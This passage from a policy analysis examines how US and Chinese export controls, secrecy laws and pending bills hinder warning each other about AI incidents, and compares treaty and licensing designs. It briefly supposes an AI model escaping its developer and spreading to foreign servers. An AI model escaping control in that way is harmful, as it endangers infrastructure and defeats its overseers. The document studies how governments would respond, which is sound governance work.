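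OpenAI's request for general authorisations, described by Lehane, has a similar limit. It covers safety work with "vetted personnel", and the developer would have no time to vet a Chinese emergency team after an incident began. The two governments could exchange lists of named staff beforehand, though each would learn something about the other's experts. Lehane also asked Washington for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The exemption would cover sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily give to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government testing body. That could make developers more willing to tell Washington about an incident, which is usually the first step in getting the details to Beijing.

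The proposals for a channel cover institutions in more detail. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could host the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. Their proposal does not discuss export controls or secrecy law. But it defines an incident fairly strictly, as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A regulator could use that definition to keep an exception from covering ordinary business.

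In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum modelled on one that the two countries' militaries use to discuss encounters at sea. Participants would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. The forum's subgroups would include industry representatives. If one of them came from a Chinese company on the Entity List, the American participants would face the same problem FIRST had with Huawei, so the organisers would need legal advice before the first meeting.

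Brookings recommends regular exchanges between technical experts, kept separate from any talks on export controls. This makes sense because Beijing could otherwise demand access to chips in return for warnings. An exception for warnings could preserve that separation, because BIS could adopt it on its own, without negotiating over what China may buy.

### Bills that would help companies share or make them report

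Several bills introduced in 2026 concern sharing or reporting within the United States. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect AI developers from antitrust claims when they share threat information in good faith. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) lists loss of control over an advanced model among the risks the bill covers. Its sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. It would let a developer discuss a failed safeguard with an American rival, but it would not protect the developer from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if the developer then explained the failure to a Chinese company.

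A discussion draft backed by Representative Lori Trahan would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 until 2035. Roll Call (2026) reported that the Act lets companies share information on cyber threats without antitrust liability. Both measures are useful precedents for a safe harbour because they protect sharing for a stated purpose and leave the rest of antitrust law in place.

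The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery. Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious ones. The government could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, an announcement from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office. The announcement does not mention foreign governments. Seven days would be too long for a model that spreads overnight, though a developer could report sooner.

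The FRONTIER Act would require "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", in the words of one sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take emergency action against a dangerous model. Such an order could stop copies on the developer's own servers but not copies in Guangzhou, so someone would still have to warn China.

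These reporting bills could make it easier to warn foreign governments by giving the U.S. government the facts earlier. They could also make developers more nervous, because the AI Incident Reporting Act would send reports to the same department that can restrict their models by letter.

### Bills that would widen the controls

Other bills would further restrict what the developer can share. The Remote Access Security Act could require a license before Chinese investigators use a model on an American server. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) noted that Congress was increasingly interested in limiting remote access to advanced computing.

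The ENFORCE Act, introduced in 2024, would have let BIS require licenses for AI systems that could pose serious national security risks, including systems that someone could foreseeably modify to become dangerous. Cremean criticises this wording as broad enough to cover ordinary commercial products. The bill would also have let BIS make American companies run security checks before working with laboratories linked to China's military. It lapsed when that Congress ended, but a similar law could cover items F and G, most of which the developer can probably send without a license today.

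Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Steptoe (2026) lists among the bills restricting developers, would go further and prohibit Americans from advancing AI capabilities in China. Explaining a failed safeguard could arguably count as advancing them, because a Chinese company might use the explanation to improve its own model.

The think tank FDD (2026) proposes a more selective approach, with methodical controls on models that pose serious cybersecurity risks and a standard way to share their capabilities with allies in advance. This might prevent a repeat of the sudden cut-off that British researchers experienced in June, but it would not help a Chinese ministry.

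If Congress or BIS widens the controls, it would be easier to include an exception for incidents at the same time than to add one later. The Wassenaar countries took four years to exclude incident response from their rules on hacking tools.

### The 1986 nuclear accident convention

The most ambitious option is a treaty that would require governments to warn each other. The usual model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had publicly acknowledged that accident only on the third day, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. China joined the convention in 1987 and the United States in 1988.

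The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then promptly supply any information it has that would help limit the harm.

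Under Article 5, that information includes the facility involved, the likely cause, what was released, the weather and any protective measures. A neighbouring country can use these facts to decide whether to keep children indoors, and the sender can provide them without disclosing the reactor's design. The sender may also give information in confidence. Each country must name a contact point available around the clock, and should answer reasonable follow-up questions as far as it can.

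An AI treaty could copy much of this. The list would contain items A and B, a plain account of item C and the type of text in item E. But governments can measure radiation at their own borders, so they have some check on a neighbour that doesn't report an accident. They may find it harder to tell where an AI model came from, especially if someone has altered it.

Even with radiation, the duty to notify does not always work. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to a probable release in Russia's southern Urals, but Russia denied having had an accident and no country sent a notification. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to harm health, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply. Under an AI treaty, governments would have similar arguments about whether an incident was serious enough to report.

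The convention also lets countries decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would probably need the same exemption for military models, since governments are unlikely to promise to report failures in their weapons.

### Five possible designs

The table compares this option with four that the United States could adopt without a treaty. No agency appears to have proposed any of these options for AI incidents.

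| Design | Legal act needed | What it leaves closed | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| License exception for incidents | A BIS rule amending the EAR | Classified information, ITAR data and any content the rule excludes | A company calls commercial help an emergency, or a government stages an incident |
| Standing license for the incident channel | A BIS license for each developer, naming recipients and technology | Developers without a license, and recipients or technology that nobody foresaw | A recipient passes the information on, or BIS threatens to revoke a license over an unrelated dispute |
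| Message types cleared in advance | BIS guidance, and instructions from the agencies that classify the facts | Answers that do not fit the form | A sender fills in the form truthfully but leaves out the worst part |
| Presidential determination | A signed decision, with a report to Congress for military items | Nuclear weapons data | A President withholds a warning to gain a concession, or reveals an ally's secrets |
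| Treaty duty | Ratification in both countries, and probably new domestic laws | Military incidents and confidential details, if it follows the 1986 model | A government reports late, or denies that the incident qualifies |

BIS could adopt a license exception quickly because the Export Control Reform Act does not require it to seek public comments first. The exception would have to expressly cover organisations on the Entity List to help Zhipu's engineers. To limit abuse, BIS could require the developer to record what it shared and report it within, say, 72 hours. BIS could also let the exception expire after two years unless renewed.

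A standing license would be easier to issue but less flexible. A large developer could apply now for a multi-year license to explain certain methods to CNCERT/CC, but a small company whose model escaped would probably not have thought to apply beforehand.

The easiest option would be to clear message types in advance. The two governments could agree on a form with fields for infected addresses, the affected product and whether the model was still spreading. Karson and Koh suggest basing such a form on existing templates, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. BIS could then confirm that a completed form contained no controlled technology, and intelligence agencies could state which facts officials may enter without further approval. No form can cover every question, though, and adding a free-text box would bring back most of the lawyer's doubts.

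A presidential determination could have the broadest scope, including both classified information and controlled technology. For items on the Munitions List, a 1990 law bars licenses for China unless the President reports to Congress that lifting the ban is in the national interest. The President could sign a determination before any incident and let a few senior officials apply it. They could then act without having to reach him first, but the determination would also be easier to misuse.

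A treaty would take the longest and might not change what a lawyer can approve. The EAR would still bind the developer unless the treaty applied directly in American courts or Congress passed a law to implement it. A treaty also seems politically out of reach. Karson and Koh want the channel to stay voluntary so that neither side has to accept enforceable commitments. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

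The best combination is probably a form cleared in advance for the first hour and a narrow license exception for the questions that follow. The form would address legal doubt, the most common obstacle to sharing items A to C. The exception would cover the few details that need a license. Decisions about sharing item H would stay with the President and the intelligence agencies, since a rule written for companies should not govern when to expose a source.

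### What China would have to change

If only the United States reformed its rules, a Chinese official would still be unable to answer many questions. A Chinese ministry could make some of the changes on China's side on its own, because they concern regulations or approvals rather than laws.

The most useful change would be to delegate approval in advance. China could give a central body, such as the Cyberspace Administration, standing authority to clear the basic facts of an incident for sharing, including infected locations in China. That body would not have to wait up to four weeks for a ruling when it is unclear whether something is a state secret. The national secrecy agency could also publish a list of incident facts that are not state secrets, so that officials would be less afraid of an investigator later deciding otherwise.

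Chinese authorities could also give standing approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law for developers to send incident logs to a named American agency. The article requires approval but does not explicitly require it case by case. Beijing would most easily accept a civilian agency with no police powers, and the approval could forbid using the logs in a prosecution.

For item D, the three agencies that wrote the software flaw regulations could add an exception for flaws that an AI model is already exploiting. In return for its own flaw reports, the United States would want a promise that Chinese intelligence would not use them. The United States could not verify that promise, so it would probably keep reporting the most sensitive flaws to the software's maker first.

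The commerce ministry has an easier opportunity because it does not appear to have finished its October list of restricted technologies. Before the list takes effect, it could extend the draft's automatic licences for public health emergencies to cover AI incidents. But the ministry has recently favoured tighter control. In July, OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) described consultations with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting advanced models and important training data.

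Beijing has some reasons of its own to accept a duty to warn affected countries. According to Karson and Koh, China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has called for systems of risk warning and emergency response. The government could add the duty to those plans without presenting it as a concession to Washington.

The United States could change its own rules before all this happened. Warning China about an escaped American model can protect American computers too, because infected machines in Guangzhou can attack hospitals in Chicago. But if Beijing made no changes, Congress would probably ask why American companies were explaining their failures to the Chinese government when Chinese companies could not explain theirs to Washington. If the American exception expired after two years, both governments would have a deadline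 for showing that warnings were going both ways.
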